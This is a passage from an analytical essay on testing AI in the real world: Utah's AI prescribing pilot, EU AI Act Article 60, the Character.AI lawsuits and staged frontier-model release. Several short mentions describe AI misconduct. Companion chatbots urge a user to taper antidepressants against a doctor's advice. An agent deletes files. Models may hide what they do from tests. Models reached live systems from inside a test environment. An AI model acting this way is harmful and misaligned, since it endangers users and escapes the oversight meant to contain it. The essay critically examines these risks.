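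The 1,250 reviewed patients are more than twice as many as in the acne pilot, and if the reviews found no failures, that would rule out an overall failure rate above about 0.24%. But spread over 192 drugs, they average fewer than seven per drug, so a problem with one drug could easily go unnoticed. The same number of reviews would have been more informative with a shorter list of drugs. Mistakes may also do more harm than in the acne pilot, since a person with diabetes who keeps taking the wrong dose can be seriously harmed.

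In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately and complaining that the board had learned of it late. State officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a physician was still approving every renewal. They said that the AI could not handle controlled substances, change a treatment plan or start a new prescription, and that they could cancel the pilot at any time if it missed its safety targets.

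That is a good defence of the first phase, but it doesn't answer the more general objection of John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, who told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. The pilot is meant to reach a phase with much less oversight, so its defenders need evidence that results from the first two phases can be used to predict how the third will go.

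The early results are encouraging but limited. The State of Utah reports that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, that the AI tends to be overcautious, and that most disagreements involved mild risks. The state has removed one drug from the list and brought in an outside evaluator. Removing the drug is a small example of the process working as intended, since physicians could still step in when the problem came up. KSL reports that members of the medical board helped develop the later acne pilot.

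Sunil cites the physician Eric Bressman and other experts, who argue that AI prescribers should meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors. This is reasonable, although human doctors also make mistakes and some of these patients would otherwise get no treatment. AI prescribers should be compared with the care patients would receive without them, which neither pilot's agreement rate measures.

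### What EU law allows

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, exempts most laboratory testing of unreleased systems but regulates tests in real-world conditions. Under Article 60, a developer may test certain high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, on real people before putting them on the market, but must first send a testing plan to the national authority and get approval. Some countries treat the plan as approved if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days. The test may last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by another six.

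Several of the rules match the conditions under which a failed experiment does little harm. Developers must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, and qualified people must oversee the test. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Law enforcement tests don't need consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but they must not harm the people involved. Developers must report any serious incident, and must suspend or end the test if they can't reduce the danger immediately. They remain liable for any damage.

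Article 60 sets no fixed limit on the number of participants or the total loss, so an authority that wants such a cap has to look for it in the testing plan. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, in which case the shop would have to follow ordinary consumer and data protection law but would not need approval for its trial in advance. EU law therefore treats low-stakes experiments much as Varshney's division suggests, provided the system is in the right category.

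Utah, by contrast, waives some of its own rules for each company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office must work with the agency that regulates the company's industry to do this.

### When small harms add up

A one-cent loss is too small to count as a harm under Varshney's definition. If a system causes a billion of these losses a day, people lose $10 million a day, but none of it counts as a safety problem because each loss is below the threshold. Similarly, a flaw that takes one minute a week from each of 100 million users wastes as many hours each week as about 40,000 full-time employees work.

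Financial losses need a limit on the total as well as on each loss. A cap of $50 per refund allows a loss of at most $10,000 over 200 cases, but $500 million over ten million cases. Wasted time and lost opportunities have no equivalent limit, and payment systems don't record them.

Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a biased advertising system that shows someone an ad for a lower-paying job instead of a better one. They don't count this as a safety issue because the harm is delayed and only hypothetical. That may be fair for any one user. But if one user in 10,000 misses out on a better job because of the bias, that is 5,000 people on a service with 50 million users. An A/B test that counts clicks will not reveal this harm, and users won't complain about an ad they never saw. The large samples in Type B experiments are informative only about outcomes that the developer has chosen to measure.

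### Character.AI and misjudged stakes

Developers may also put a product in the wrong category. Character.AI offers conversations with invented characters, including friends and romantic partners. In an interview with the venture capital firm a16z, an investor in the company, co-founder Noam Shazeer said it started there because friends could launch quickly, since "It's just entertainment". A product that acted as a doctor would be much slower to launch, he argued, because its makers would have to be very careful about false information.

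In Varshney's terms, this treats companionship as a Type B application. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its characters. Other families later sued over the deaths and injuries of their children. In November 2025, about three years after the service opened to the public, the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

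The lawsuits don't prove that the chatbots caused the deaths. Any service with millions of users will have some who die by suicide, and only a comparison with similar people who didn't use the service could show whether it raised the risk. But the case against calling the product low-stakes doesn't depend on that comparison. A suicide is irreversible, and other people can't easily notice warning signs in private conversations. Every user talks to the same model, and children cannot meaningfully accept such a risk. The product could fail all five conditions even if it helped most of its users.

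Much of this was foreseeable. In the same interview, Shazeer said the product would meet a need among billions of lonely people, so the company expected vulnerable users from the start. It could have worked out what a bad reply might do to a lonely child without knowing how the model worked. In August 2024, Shazeer told Fortune (2024) that building language models is like alchemy and that "we just have no clue what's going to happen". If that is right, a developer has little reason to assume that a chatbot will stick to entertainment.

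Conversations with companion chatbots can also easily turn into medical advice. Testers for the Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) posed as a user taking antidepressants. Two companion characters eventually supported tapering off the drugs and wrote personalised plans for it, and one encouraged the user to follow its advice instead of a doctor's. Utah requires physicians to approve an acne cream for the first 100 patients, but these characters gave riskier medical advice without any review. Regulators and developers should therefore classify a product by what people can use it for, including unintended uses.

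Limiting the launch to adults and having people read a sample of conversations, with the users' consent, might have revealed some of these problems earlier. It would also have been slower and more expensive, and it would have weakened the argument for starting with friends.

### Gradual release of frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, often defend releasing them in stages as a way to learn. In an early example, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, watching for misuse before releasing each larger version. In the 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, argued more broadly that developers can't foresee everything people will do with a model, so they need a tight loop of releasing, learning and correcting. He also argued that gradual progress gives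 the public and governments time to adapt, whereas years of secret development may confront them with a much larger change at once.

Recent accidents give this argument some support. After the PocketOS accident, Railway changed its deletion process in a way that protects its customers from many future mistakes, including some by agents that don't exist yet. Nobody had to predict exactly how the agent would go wrong. Millions of users also try things no test team would think of, and most of the resulting failures are small enough to fix.

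The objection to this approach is that people must survive a failure to learn from it. Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that developers must therefore succeed on the "first critical try" with an AI system capable of killing everyone. He considers success with weaker systems poor evidence that they will, because methods that control those systems may stop working on much more capable ones.

The same logic applies to any permanent disaster, so it matters even to people who reject that forecast. Staged release limits harm only when the harm grows with the number of users. If an agent occasionally deletes its user's files, giving it to 1% of customers prevents 99% of the losses. But suppose one user in a million wants to cause mass deaths and a model could make that possible. If the company has 100 million customers, a release to 1% of them still reaches a million people, with a 63% chance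 of including at least one such user. A first stage of 1,000 carefully vetted organisations would be far safer than one of a million anonymous customers. Releasing the model's weights for anyone to download is worse than either, because the company cannot take them back.

Much of the dispute is about whether small failures will come before large ones. If every dangerous tendency first appears in a mild, recoverable form, gradual release gives developers a chance to correct it. The 2026 testing accidents offer evidence for both sides, because Anthropic's audits had given mild warnings of the faults involved but not of how far the models would go. A model that recognises tests or hides what it is doing could give even less warning.

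Learning also takes time. If a harm takes six months to appear and a company replaces its model every three, the company will have replaced the model twice before it sees the harm. Each stage of a release needs to last longer than its failures take to appear, which is a much stricter requirement than releasing the model to a few users first.

Altman accepts part of the objection in his essay. He writes that the balance of benefits and risks could shift at some point, and that OpenAI would then significantly change its plans for continuous release. That point would be hard to recognise in advance, because a company would see a long run of minor failures whether or not the next one was going to be catastrophic.

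Gradual release is a good way to learn about repairable failures that harm one customer at a time. If a failure could be permanent and widespread, developers need evidence from isolated tests, and from limits that hold even if the model misbehaves, before any outside user gets access. Some of that evidence has to come even earlier, because OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's live systems from inside a test environment. Keeping the models from customers would not have prevented that accident.
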